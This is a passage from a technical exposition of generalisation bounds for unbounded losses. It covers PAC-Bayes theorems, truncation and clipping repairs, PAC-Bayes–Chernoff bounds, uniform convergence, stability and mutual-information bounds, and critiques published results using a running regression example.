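where ρ(w) and π(w) are the densities. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if ρ gives positive probability to a set of hypotheses that has prior probability 0. With a uniform prior on M hypotheses and a posterior concentrated on one of them, the divergence is ln M, the price of a union bound. For two Gaussians with covariance σ_π²I whose means are a vector m apart, it is ‖m‖²/(2σ_π²).

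The proof rests on the change-of-measure inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For every function h of the hypothesis,

E_ρ h(w) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π exp(h(w)).

Alquier proves the inequality with the exponential tilting used to prove Hoeffding's lemma. Let π_h be the prior multiplied by exp(h) and rescaled to total probability 1. By the definition of KL divergence, KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ h + ln E_π exp(h). The left side is at least 0, so E_ρ h ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π exp(h), with equality when ρ = π_h.

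### The general theorem

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin published the following theorem in 2016. Fix a temperature λ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors ρ satisfy

E_ρ R(w) ≤ E_ρ R̂(w) + (1/λ)[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ, n)],

where Ψ(λ, n) = ln E_π E exp(λ(R(w) − R̂(w))), and the inner expectation is over training sets.

1. Apply the change-of-measure inequality to h(w) = λ(R(w) − R̂(w)). This gives λE_ρ[R − R̂] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln ξ, with ξ = E_π exp(λ(R(w) − R̂(w))).
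2. The variable ξ depends on the training set but not on ρ. By Markov's inequality, ξ ≤ E[ξ]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This single event covers all posteriors at once.
3. Since the prior does not depend on the data, we can exchange the two expectations in E[ξ]. Its logarithm is Ψ(λ, n).

The tail assumption affects the bound only through Ψ, which depends on every hypothesis in the prior's support, including those no algorithm would ever choose, but not on the posterior. Ψ involves an average of an exponential over the prior, so hypotheses with tiny prior probability can dominate that average.

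### One variance factor and the choice of temperature

Suppose the lower tail of every hypothesis's loss is sub-Gaussian with the same variance factor σ². For each w, the log-MGF of the gap at λ is then at most λ²σ²/(2n), so Ψ(λ, n) ≤ λ²σ²/(2n) whatever the prior. The theorem becomes

E_ρ R(w) ≤ E_ρ R̂(w) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λσ²/(2n).

A larger λ reduces the divergence term and increases the last term. At λ = n the last term is σ²/2, which does not shrink as n grows. At λ = √n every term except the empirical risk is divided by √n, so the bound converges if the divergence stays bounded.

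The temperature λ = √(2n(KL + ln(1/δ)))/σ minimises the bound, but it can't be used directly because λ must be chosen independently of the data and the KL divergence depends on the data. The usual remedy is to fix several temperatures in advance and take a union bound over them. With 14 temperatures, this adds ln 14 ≈ 2.6 to ln(1/δ).

A mistake in λ can make the bound much larger. For M hypotheses, a uniform prior and a loss in [0, C], the best temperature is √(8n ln(M/δ))/C. Alquier prints this with the logarithm in the denominator, although the bound that follows uses the correct value. With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the printed temperature would make the bound eight times larger. Alquier also points out that if the algorithm uses λ, a poor choice affects the predictions as well as the bound.

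### Temperature n and Bayesian inference

For a given λ, the bound is minimised by the Gibbs posterior, which is proportional to π(w) exp(−λR̂(w)). When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, such as the Gaussian NLL, exp(−nR̂(w)) is the likelihood of the training labels, so the Gibbs posterior at λ = n is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

Germain and colleagues use the bound to give a frequentist reason for choosing models by marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian method. Let Z be the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the prior. For the Bayesian posterior, nE_ρ R̂ + KL(ρ‖π) equals −ln Z, so the bound at λ = n is −ln(Zδ)/n plus Ψ(n, n)/n. If Ψ(n, n)/n is the same for all the models compared, the model with the largest marginal likelihood also has the smallest bound. In their example, which fits polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve, the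 marginal likelihood is largest for degree 3. The empirical risk falls sharply from degree 2 to 3 and only slightly afterwards, while the divergence keeps rising.

The link to Bayesian inference requires λ = n, the temperature at which Ψ is hardest to control.

### The sub-gamma corollary and its constant gap

To cover unbounded losses, Germain and colleagues assume that R(w) − ℓ(w, z) is sub-gamma with variance factor v and scale c < 1 when w comes from the prior and z from the data distribution. In their corollary, they then set λ = n and replace Ψ(n, n)/n with the constant v/(2(1 − c)).

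In the running example, the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_π² = 1/100 per coordinate. The formulas then give v ≈ 0.280 and c = σ_π²/s² = 0.005, so the gap is 0.141. For training sets of up to a million examples, the sub-gamma bound is lower than both of the bounded-loss bounds computed for comparison, which use a loss cropped to [1, 4].

Their derivation of v does not meet their own definition of sub-gamma, which requires one v for all t between 0 and 1/c. Their v is proportional to 1/t, so it grows without limit as t approaches 0. They then set t = 1, which does no harm in itself because the corollary uses the log-MGF only at that value.

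The derivation does explain the gap, however. It replaces the factor exp(−r²/(2s²)), which comes from the observed loss, by 1. What remains is ln E_π exp(κ(w)/2), where κ(w)/2 is the quadratic part of the population risk. This is close to the prior average of κ(w)/2, which is

(20/100 + 1/4 + 1/9)/4 = 0.140.

The gap is therefore almost exactly the prior's average quadratic loss. The bound uses only the fact that the quadratic part of the empirical risk cannot be negative, so more data does not reduce the gap. Keeping the discarded factor would lower the log-MGF at t = 1 from 0.141 to 0.017.

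The comparison with the cropped-loss bounds also favours the new corollary, because Germain and colleagues use the Bayesian posterior for every bound, although it minimises only those with λ = n. They acknowledge this for the bound with λ = √n. At n = 10,000, if we replace training averages by their expectations, the Bayesian posterior has an average risk of 1.294 and a divergence of 41.5. The sub-gamma formula then gives 1.440, and the cropped-loss bound with λ = √n gives 1.785. The cropped-loss bound falls to 1.417 if we use the sharper Hoeffding constant and the Gibbs posterior for λ = 100, whose divergence is only 2.1. Cropping makes almost no difference to the risk here, because it affects only residuals beyond 3.3.

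### An expectation that does not factorise

The proof of the corollary has a more serious problem. It writes the exponential of the summed gaps as a product over the n examples and takes the expectation of each factor separately. This is correct for a fixed w, but the expectation is also over w, and the n factors are dependent because they all share the same w.

Let m(w) be the MGF of R(w) − ℓ(w, z) at λ/n for one fixed hypothesis w. The theorem requires ln E_π[m(w)ⁿ], but the proof computes ln (E_π m(w))ⁿ. By Jensen's inequality, the second is never larger than the first, so the mistake can only make the bound too small. For example, suppose the prior puts half its mass on hypotheses with constant loss and half on hypotheses whose loss is Gaussian with variance 1. With λ = n = 100, the correct value is 49.3, but the proof's expression gives 28.1.

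The sub-Gaussian corollary in the same paper has the same flaw. The proof works if the same variance factor holds for each hypothesis separately, because we can then bound m(w)ⁿ before averaging over w. Germain and colleagues do this correctly for bounded losses.

In the running example, we can calculate Ψ directly. For a fixed w, the log-MGF of the gap is λκ(w)/2 − (n/2) ln(1 + λκ(w)/n). Averaging its exponential over the prior gives an integral over w. For large ‖w‖, the factor exp(λκ(w)/2) grows like exp(λ‖w‖²/(2s²)), while the prior density falls like exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ_π²)). The remaining factor falls only like a power of ‖w‖. The integral is therefore finite exactly when

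λ < s²/σ_π² = 200.

With λ = n, Ψ is infinite from n = 200 onwards, so the general theorem gives no finite bound for most of the sample sizes in the experiment. At n = 100, Ψ(n, n)/n is about 0.02, so the stated gap of 0.141 is valid there. At n = 199, the ratio exceeds 8.

The corollary's claim for all posteriors is false, so no other proof could establish it. When n = 10,000, about 80% of training sets have at least one coordinate j, out of 20, for which the training average of xⱼ² is below 0.98. For such a training set, we can choose a posterior with the prior's covariance and centre it at distance M from 0 along coordinate j. As M grows, its generalisation gap grows faster than 0.005M². The divergence is 50M², which contributes exactly 0.005M² after division by n. The inequality therefore fails for large enough M, and a larger constant would not prevent this. The corollary allows failures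 in only 5% of training sets.

The posterior in the experiment is very different because it concentrates near w*. Its true risk lies well below the plotted bound, but the corollary does not prove that it must.

### The exact formula and its convergence

Shalaeva and colleagues restate the theorem of Germain and colleagues for the squared error, with λ restricted to values below 1/c. This removes the factorisation problem, because the factor exp(−λR̂(w)) is at most 1 for the whole training set and the proof no longer has to separate the examples. The constant gap remains, and the restatement introduces a slip by multiplying ‖w*‖² by the prior variance, which makes that part of the gap 100 times too small in the running example.

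Their main theorem keeps the factor and evaluates it with the chi-square MGF. For the Gaussian NLL it gives

Ψ(λ, n) = ln E_π[exp(λκ(w)/2) · (1 + λκ(w)/n)^(−n/2)].

For the squared error, 2v(w) replaces κ(w). The resulting formula is exact and always improves on the earlier one, as Shalaeva and colleagues say. They state it for any prior and any λ > 0, which is correct if Ψ is allowed to be infinite.

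Whether Ψ is finite depends on the prior's tail. It is finite at every temperature if the prior has bounded support, and infinite at every temperature if the prior has exponential tails, as a Laplace distribution does. With a Gaussian prior, Ψ is finite only if λ < s²/σ_π² for the NLL, or 2λσₓ²σ_π² < 1 for the squared error.

The paper's two claims about convergence need this condition. Shalaeva and colleagues argue that, for a fixed λ, Ψ tends to 0 as n grows, leaving (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ, which is small when λ is large. With a Gaussian prior, Ψ tends to 0 if λ is below the threshold, but above it Ψ is infinite for every n. In the running example, the penalty is therefore at least ln 20/200 = 0.015, even when the posterior equals the prior.

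They also let the temperature grow as λ = n^(1/d) ln(1/δ), which eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. For the squared error in the running example, the threshold is 50. With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, λ passes it at n = 279. With d = 20, λ stays below the threshold until n exceeds 10²⁴, but it grows so slowly that the bound hardly improves with data. At a million examples, λ is only about 6. Their simplified upper bound for Ψ, ln E_π exp(2λ²v(w)²/n), is infinite for a Gaussian prior at every temperature because its exponent grows like ‖w‖⁴.

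Could we shrink the prior variance as λ grows? This keeps Ψ finite but makes the divergence expensive. A posterior with mean m has KL(ρ‖π) ≥ ‖m‖²/(2σ_π²) for a prior centred at 0. Combined with λ < s²/σ_π², this gives

KL(ρ‖π)/λ > ‖m‖²/(2s²).

For a posterior centred at w*, the penalty always exceeds 0.0625, which is how much higher the risk of w = 0 is than that of w*. So no zero-centred Gaussian prior with the same variance in every direction can make this bound converge for such a posterior, however large n is. Centring the prior at an estimate from separate data would help, because the penalty then depends on the distance between the prior and posterior centres.

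Shalaeva and colleagues also treat time series, where the inputs are dependent. Their bound then contains the smallest eigenvalue of the joint covariance matrix of all inputs. Even for a fixed λ at which everything is finite, Ψ generally tends to a positive limit. This limit increases with the difference between the covariance of one input and this eigenvalue.

### Restricting the posterior or clipping the loss

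The simplest repair is to restrict the hypotheses to a bounded set B. Let π_B be the prior conditioned on B. For every posterior supported in B,

KL(ρ‖π_B) = KL(ρ‖π) + ln π(B) ≤ KL(ρ‖π).

We can therefore apply the theorem with π_B and still compute the divergence from the original Gaussian prior. In practice, we only have to truncate the posterior. An untruncated Gaussian posterior would have infinite divergence from π_B.

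In the running example, let B be the set of vectors with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The prior probability outside B is about 10⁻¹², yet removing this region makes Ψ finite at every λ. Since κ(w) is at most 1.18 on B, the variance factor 0.70 works for every hypothesis in B. For n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the corresponding Gibbs posterior lies almost entirely inside B. Its average risk is 1.303, its divergence is 18.3, and the bound is 1.360. If we average the exact MGF over π_B instead of using the largest variance factor, the bound falls to 1.327.

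Clipping the loss also works, and it doesn't change the prior or the posterior. If the clipped loss has range b, then Ψ ≤ λ²b²/(8n) for every prior. As before, the proof doesn't need a good event, but it must add the clipping bias. This bias is averaged over the posterior, so the prior's distant hypotheses no longer matter. If the loss is capped at 1 above its lower limit, with the same λ and posterior, the bound is 1.337 and the bias is below 10⁻⁶.

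### A range that depends on the hypothesis

A different approach lets each hypothesis have its own range. Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Unleashed*, assume that the loss of w always lies between 0 and some finite K(w). Hoeffding's lemma, applied to each hypothesis separately, gives

Ψ(λ, n) ≤ ln E_π exp(λ²K(w)²/(8n)).

Their version has 2 instead of 8, because they apply the lemma to an interval of width 2K(w), as Germain and colleagues did.

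The paper's main example is linear regression with the absolute error, where ‖x‖ ≤ B and |y| ≤ C, so K(w) = B‖w‖ + C. The exponent is quadratic in ‖w‖, and a Gaussian prior can be used if its variance satisfies σ_π² < 4n/(λ²B²). With the paper's constant, the limit is a quarter of this. At λ = √n the limit does not depend on n, so a fixed prior works for every sample size and the bound converges. For the squared error, K(w)² grows like ‖w‖⁴, so no Gaussian prior can be used.

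The limit on the prior variance can be severe. In one experiment by Haddouche and colleagues, d = 10 and B² = 1,000. At λ = √n, their prior has variance 0.0005 per coordinate, although they draw the true coefficients with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A posterior centred at the true coefficients typically has a divergence of about 190,000 from the prior. They reduce the resulting penalty by searching over temperatures.

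They also combine this condition with clipping. Their bound on the clipping bias is K(w) whenever K(w) exceeds the cap, even if the loss rarely does. Their general theorem also requires the prior and posterior to have the same support, which rules out a truncated Gaussian posterior with a Gaussian prior. The change-of-measure inequality does not require equal supports.

In 2026, *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* reused the idea but handled labels and dimension better. For the absolute error, the paper subtracts |y|, the loss of w = 0. The difference lies between −B‖w‖ and B‖w‖, and a Hoeffding bound applies to the average of |y|. With λ = √n/(Bσ_π√(d + 1)), the Gaussian integral gives Ψ/λ ≤ Bσ_π√(d + 1)/(2√n). This grows like the square root of the dimension, while the corresponding term in the earlier theorem grows linearly.

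### PAC-Bayes–Chernoff bounds

The repairs so far all bound an exponential average over the prior. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses* (Casado, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an ordinary average over the posterior. Let Λ_w(t) be the log-MGF of R(w) − ℓ(w, z) at t ≥ 0. Its Cramér transform, Λ*_w(a) = sup over t ≥ 0 of [ta − Λ_w(t)], is the best exponent the Chernoff bound can give. The difference R(w) − R̂(w) is written gap(w).

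1. For each w and c > 0, the Chernoff bound gives P(nΛ*_w(gap(w)) ≥ c) ≤ exp(−c). This is the tail of an exponential variable X with mean 1.
2. Since E exp((1 − 1/n)X) = n, it follows that E exp((n − 1)Λ*_w(gap(w))) ≤ n. This holds for every w, however large its loss.
3. The change-of-measure inequality with h(w) = (n − 1)Λ*_w(gap(w)), followed by Markov's inequality, gives E_ρ Λ*_w(gap(w)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1) for all ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
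4. By definition, Λ*_w(gap(w)) ≥ t · gap(w) − Λ_w(t) for every t. Averaging over ρ and dividing by t > 0 gives

E_ρ R(w) ≤ E_ρ R̂(w) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(t(n − 1)) + E_ρ Λ_w(t)/t.

The event in step 3 does not involve t, so we may choose t after seeing the data. The price is ln n, and Casado and colleagues note that a union bound over temperatures can cost as little as ln ln n. If w has a sub-Gaussian lower tail with variance factor σ²(w), the best t gives

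E_ρ R(w) ≤ E_ρ R̂(w) + √(2E_ρ[σ²(w)] · (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

This suits the running example, where σ²(w) = κ(w)²/2, because it allows the Gaussian prior and the ordinary Bayesian posterior. That posterior puts almost no weight on the region far from w* where κ is large. At n = 10,000 the penalty is 0.0042 and the bound is 1.299.

That calculation uses the true κ(w), which depends on the unknown w* and noise variance. If the prediction error is Gaussian, as it is for Gaussian data, we can get a bound without knowing its variance. Let q(w) = κ(w)/2 be the quadratic part of the population risk, so that σ²(w) = 2q(w)². Under a Gaussian posterior, E_ρ[q²] is at most 3(E_ρ q)². Let k = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1). Then the penalty is at most 2√(3k) · E_ρ q. Solving for E_ρ q bounds it by the quadratic part of the average empirical risk divided by 1 − 2√(3k), provided this denominator is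 positive. Here k = 0.0054, and the bound is 1.304.

| Bound for n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 | Temperature | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-gamma formula (not valid here) | 10,000 | 1.440 |
| Exact Ψ, Gaussian prior | 100 | 1.406 |
| Posterior in the unit ball, one variance factor | 1,000 | 1.360 |
| Clipped loss | 1,000 | 1.337 |
| Posterior in the unit ball, averaged MGF | 1,000 | 1.327 |
| PAC-Bayes–Chernoff, unknown κ | chosen afterwards | 1.304 |
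| PAC-Bayes–Chernoff, known κ | chosen afterwards | 1.299 |

The true coefficients have risk 1.293, and w = 0 has risk 1.356. Only the last four bounds prove that the learned posterior beats w = 0.

Casado and colleagues have neural networks in mind, where one factor for all hypotheses is especially wasteful. They trained the image classifier InceptionV3 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and found that the variance of its log-loss was 3.6 after ordinary training, 2.2 with a penalty on large weights and 12.6 after training on shuffled labels. With all weights at zero, the variance was 0. Under their bound, the best posterior for a fixed t is no longer a Gibbs posterior, because it also gives less weight to hypotheses with a large Λ_w(t).

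One of the paper's corollaries assumes that the squared length of the loss's gradient in w is at most L and that the loss at w = 0 is constant. The paper bounds Λ_w(t) by 2Lt²‖w‖², which should give 8L under the square root after optimising t, but the corollary has 2L. The corollary is still correct, because the loss of w stays within √L‖w‖ of a constant. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds Λ_w(t) by Lt²‖w‖²/2, which gives 2L.

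### Bounds for a single hypothesis

People usually deploy one hypothesis instead of drawing a new one from the posterior for each prediction. If the loss is convex in w, Jensen's inequality implies that the population risk of the posterior mean is at most the posterior's average population risk. The Gaussian NLL with a fixed s and a linear model is convex in w, so every valid bound in the table also applies to the population risk of the posterior mean.

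Neural networks do not have convex losses, so *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* considers the difference between the loss at the posterior mean and the average loss under the posterior. The generalisation gap at the mean is the posterior's average gap plus the generalisation gap of this difference. The paper bounds this second term for smooth losses, using how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in the weights. Its theorem covers the Huber loss but not the absolute error, which has a kink at 0.

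The same Ψ also gives a bound for a single random draw from the posterior. Changing from the prior to ρ inside the expectation introduces the factor π(w)/ρ(w), and Markov's inequality then applies to the training set and the draw together. With probability at least 1 − δ over both,

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + (1/λ)[ln(ρ(w)/π(w)) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ, n)].

For a Gibbs posterior, ln(ρ(w)/π(w)) equals −λR̂(w) − ln Z_λ, where Z_λ is the prior average of exp(−λR̂(w)). The empirical risk cancels, leaving

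R(w) ≤ (1/λ)[−ln Z_λ + ln(1/δ) + Ψ(λ, n)].

The right side is the same for every draw and equals the general theorem's bound on the Gibbs posterior's average risk, but the failure probability now includes the chance of an unlucky draw. The condition on Ψ is unchanged, so λ must still be below 200 with the Gaussian prior of the running example.

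## Using the loss bound in uniform-convergence, stability and mutual-information theorems

PAC-Bayes theorems need a bound on the loss's moment-generating function (MGF) averaged over a prior. Uniform-convergence and stability theorems need a concentration inequality for a complicated function of the training set. Mutual-information theorems need a bound on the MGF when the hypothesis and data are drawn independently of each other.

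### The mean of the largest gap

A uniform-convergence theorem bounds the largest gap over a whole class of hypotheses,

F = sup over w of [R(w) − R̂(w)].

The bound holds for every w in the class, including the one the algorithm picks. The proof splits F into its mean, E F, and its fluctuation, F − E F, and bounds each separately.

1. R(w) is the expected empirical risk of w on a second, independent training set z′₁, …, z′ₙ. Moving this expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so E F is at most the expected supremum of the average of ℓ(w, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ).
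2. Exchanging zᵢ and z′ᵢ flips the sign of the i-th difference but leaves the joint distribution unchanged. We can therefore multiply each difference by an independent fair sign εᵢ = ±1.
3. Taking the supremum of the two halves separately gives E F ≤ 2 E sup over w of (1/n) Σ εᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ).

The expectation on the right, without the factor 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how strongly the losses can correlate with random signs. None of these steps requires a bounded loss.

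For the absolute error |y − w·x| in the running example, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, a standard contraction inequality removes the absolute value, because the absolute value never changes faster than its argument. This leaves the mean length of a sum of randomly signed inputs, so E F ≤ 2√(d/n), which is 0.089 for d = 20 and n = 10,000.

### The fluctuation

Only F − E F needs a tail assumption. The usual proof applies McDiarmid's inequality, which requires that changing one example changes F by a bounded amount.

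A condition weaker than McDiarmid's bounded differences is enough. Suppose that, for each k, F is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σₖ² when all examples except the k-th are held fixed, whatever their values. Then F is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ₁² + … + σₙ². The proof is the same as McDiarmid's, whose condition gives σₖ² = cₖ²/4.

Maurer and Pontil prove a version with sub-Gaussian norms. Its bound is exp(−t²/(32eV)), where V is the largest value of the sum of the squared norms. Optimising the last line of their proof gives 64e instead of 32e. When each norm has its own upper limit, the version with variance factors avoids these constants.

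Their main results cover sub-exponential tails. Let Nₖ be the sub-exponential norm of F, centred, as a function of the k-th example alone. Let V be the largest value that N₁² + … + Nₙ² can take, and M the largest value of any single Nₖ. Then

P(F − E F > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4e²V + 2eMt)).

This tail is Gaussian for small t and exponential for large t. A second inequality resembles Bernstein's. Its simplest form changes 4e²V to 2V₄ and 2eM to 4eM, where V₄ is V with each Nₖ² replaced by the square root of the corresponding fourth moment. This form is much tighter when the norms are large compared with the typical fluctuations.

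The proofs use the entropy method, where the entropy of a random variable is the KL divergence of its exponentially tilted distribution from the original one. The entropy of F is at most the tilted average of the sum of the one-example entropies, and integrating the entropy of tF over t recovers the log-MGF. A tail condition on each example separately therefore controls F.

### Lipschitz losses and the constant 16e

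For uniform convergence, Maurer and Pontil assume that every loss in the class is Lipschitz in the data with the same constant L, so |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w, z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖. If N is the sub-exponential norm of ‖z‖ and n ≥ ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ

F ≤ 2 × (Rademacher complexity) + 16e·L·N·√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The paper remarks that a direct argument improves the constant 16e, which is about 43.5. Replacing one example changes F by at most L‖z − z′‖/n, so the k-th norm is at most 2LN/n, and substituting this into the paper's first inequality gives the constant 8e instead.

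Even with the constant 8e, the bound is too loose to be useful in the running example. For the absolute error with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, we can measure distance by ‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|, which makes L = 1 and N at most 4.90. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the fluctuation term is 3.69 with the constant 16e and 1.84 with 8e. Both exceed 0.48, the expected absolute error of the hypothesis w = 0. Applying the fourth-moment inequality directly reduces the term to 0.20, so most of the looseness comes from converting to norms.

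### Squared losses

The Lipschitz bound does not cover the Gaussian NLL. The derivative of r²/(2s²) with respect to the label is r/s², which is unbounded, so even a single hypothesis has no finite Lipschitz constant L.

Maurer and Pontil handle a squared loss in another problem, principal subspace analysis, where the aim is to find a k-dimensional subspace that represents the data well. The loss of a projection P is the squared distance ‖Px − x‖². This equals ‖x‖² minus the inner product of the matrices P and xxᵀ, so it is quadratic in x but linear in xxᵀ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the matrix part of the gap is at most √k times the distance between the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ and its expectation, for all projections at once. The theorem then only needs concentration for an average of random matrices, plus that of ‖x‖². If ‖x‖ is sub-Gaussian, the norm of xxᵀ, which is ‖x‖², is sub-exponential.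 The result is

F ≤ 16e(√k + 1)·N₂²·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where N₂ is the sub-Gaussian norm of ‖x‖.

The same method works for regression. Let v = (x, y) combine the input and label, and let u = (−w, 1), so that r = u·v and r² is the inner product of uuᵀ and vvᵀ. If ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the norm of uuᵀ is at most 2, so with s² = 2, F is at most half the distance between the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ and its expectation.

In the running example at n = 10,000, this makes E F at most 0.104. But the vector inequality that Maurer and Pontil use in their subspace theorem bounds F itself by 5.4. Applying their fourth-moment inequality directly bounds it by 0.53.

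For an upper bound on the risk, the one-sided inequality of Eshima and colleagues is tighter still. F cannot exceed the largest population risk in the class, so it is bounded above. Changing one example can raise F by at most the largest loss that any allowed w has on the old example, divided by n. The second moment of that largest loss gives a fluctuation term of 0.16 and a total bound of 0.26, which holds for every w in the unit ball without truncation. The direct bound for a single hypothesis in the ball was at most 0.0204, so the bound for the whole class is more than 12 times as large.

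### The sub-Gaussian diameter

*Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (Kontorovich, 2013) replaces the range of an example with a typical distance between two examples. Let ρ be a distance on the space of examples, let z and z′ be independently drawn examples, and let ε be an independent fair random sign. The sub-Gaussian diameter Δ is the square root of the smallest variance factor of ερ(z, z′).

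A standard Gaussian variable on the real line has infinite ordinary diameter because two values can be arbitrarily far apart. The signed distance has the same distribution as z − z′, which is Gaussian with variance 2, so Δ = √2. For d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the usual Euclidean distance, comparing even moments with those of a Gaussian gives Δ = √(2d). By Hoeffding's lemma, Δ never exceeds the ordinary diameter.

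Suppose that replacing any example zₖ by z′ₖ changes a function f of n independent examples by at most a·ρ(zₖ, z′ₖ). Kontorovich proves that

P(f − Ef > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2na²Δ²)).

The proof follows McDiarmid's, with one new step. When z replaces z′, f changes by at most aρ(z, z′) in absolute value, and swapping the two reverses the sign of the change. Averaging over both orders turns the exponential into a hyperbolic cosine, which grows with the absolute value of its argument, so replacing the change in f with aρ(z, z′) gives an upper bound. For data with a finite diameter D, using Δ ≤ D gives an exponent four times smaller than McDiarmid's.

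Here are the fluctuation terms for the absolute error over the unit ball, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05:

| Method | Fluctuation term |
|---|---|
| Maurer and Pontil, Lipschitz bound with 16e | 3.69 |
| Maurer and Pontil, fourth moments | 0.20 |
| Kontorovich, Δ ≤ 7.17 | 0.18 |
| Truncation by norms, then McDiarmid | 0.17 |
| One-sided inequality of Eshima and colleagues | 0.12 |

Truncation does surprisingly well in this comparison. Because of the supremum over all w in the ball, the other methods must already account for the full length of the input vector, so bounding the loss through norms makes the result only slightly looser. However, the truncated range grows with n, while Δ stays fixed.

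Maurer and Pontil extend the idea to a sub-exponential diameter Δ₁, the sub-exponential norm of ρ(z, z′). Their printed formula has two errors in the denominator. Substituting the diameter into their general inequality gives 4e²na²Δ₁² + 2eaΔ₁t, but the paper has 4e instead of 4e² in the first term and omits the Lipschitz constant a from the second.

### Stability

A stable algorithm's output changes little when we replace one training example. Uniform stability with constant β means the replacement changes the loss on any test example by at most β. For an unbounded loss, such a β may not exist, because one extreme training example can move the hypothesis arbitrarily far.

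Kontorovich therefore lets the change depend on the distance between the old and new examples. Consider the loss on a test example after training on z₁, …, zₙ as a function of all n + 1 examples. The algorithm is totally Lipschitz stable if replacing any one of them by z′ changes this loss by at most βρ(z, z′). The theorem states that, for every ε > 0,

P(R(ŵ) − R̂(ŵ) > ½β²Δ² + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²/(18nβ²Δ²)),

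where ŵ is the learned hypothesis.

The tail assumption enters the bound on the gap's fluctuation through Δ. The term ½β²Δ², which is meant to bound the expected gap, does not do so in general. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 multiplies both β and the expected gap by 0.01 but multiplies ½β²Δ² by 0.0001, so the inequality fails for a small enough multiple of any loss with a positive expected gap. The error is in a symmetry step that assumes a certain difference of losses changes sign when two examples are swapped. That difference is at most βρ(z, z′) in absolute value, so the expected gap is at most βEρ(z, z′), which is at most βΔ.

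The definition is also too strict, because β must also bound how much the loss changes when the test example moves. The bound is useful only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n, and Kontorovich asks for order 1/n, so the loss would have to become almost constant in the test example as n grows. For the sample mean and the absolute loss |w − z|, moving the test example by one unit can change the loss by one unit, so β is at least 1. With standard Gaussian data, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's fluctuation term is 1,038.

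We can repair this by using β for the training examples only and a separate constant L for the test example. Replacing one training example then changes the population risk by at most βρ. It changes the empirical risk by at most (β + L/n)ρ, because the replaced example is also one of the n test points in the average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ŵ) − R̂(ŵ) ≤ βEρ(z, z′) + (2β + L/n)·Δ·√(2n ln(1/δ)).

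For the sample mean, β = 1/n and L = 1, and the bound is 0.104. The gap exceeds about 0.010 with probability 5%, so the repaired bound is valid but ten times too large.

The squared error is not Lipschitz, so this theorem does not apply to it either. One could restrict the data to a region where the loss is Lipschitz and then use Combes's extension of McDiarmid's inequality, which also allows joint restrictions, such as a limit on the sample mean.

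### The mutual-information bound

A mutual-information theorem bounds E[R(W) − R̂(W)], the expected gap between the learned hypothesis W's risk and its empirical risk on the training set S. The mutual information I(S;W) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and W and the product of their marginals. It is 0 if the algorithm ignores the data.

In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky (2017) assume that the loss ℓ(w, z) is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² for every w. Their theorem follows from the change-of-measure inequality used for PAC-Bayes.

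1. Let W̄ have the distribution of W but be independent of S. For every λ > 0, the inequality gives λE[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ I(S;W) + ln E exp(λ(R(W̄) − R̂(W̄))).
2. For each fixed w, the log-MGF of R(w) − R̂(w) at λ is at most λ²σ²/(2n). This bound is the same for all w, so it still holds after averaging the exponential over W̄.
3. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2n·I(S;W))/σ gives

E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √(2σ²·I(S;W)/n).

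The proof uses the tail assumption only in step 2, at positive λ, so only the lower tail of the loss matters. It does not assume that the loss is bounded. If the algorithm chooses from M hypotheses, I(S;W) is at most ln M. For a million hypotheses, a loss in [0, 1] and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.026.

### Fixed hypotheses and independent draws

Papers in this area use two sub-Gaussian conditions. The first fixes w and bounds the MGF of the loss on a fresh example z, centred at R(w). *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (Hellström and Durisi, 2020) uses this condition. The second draws W̄ and z independently and bounds the MGF of ℓ(W̄, z), centred at its overall mean.

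The first condition does not imply the second. If the loss is w² for every example, it is constant for each fixed w, so its variance factor is 0. But if W̄ is Gaussian, ℓ(W̄, z) has a chi-square tail. Xu and Raginsky infer the second condition from the first without subtracting R(w), which is not valid in general. Their theorem still holds because the gap R(w) − R̂(w), used in the proof above, has mean 0 for every w.

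The second condition does not replace the first in that proof either, because the n losses in R̂(W̄) share the same W̄ and so are not independent. The second condition is enough for a bound that treats one example at a time.

Such a bound is often necessary anyway. Hellström and Durisi point out that I(S;W) is infinite if W is a deterministic function of S and both are continuous, as in least squares. The remedy, due to Bu and colleagues, is to apply the change of measure to each pair (W, zᵢ) separately:

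E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ²·I(W;zᵢ)).

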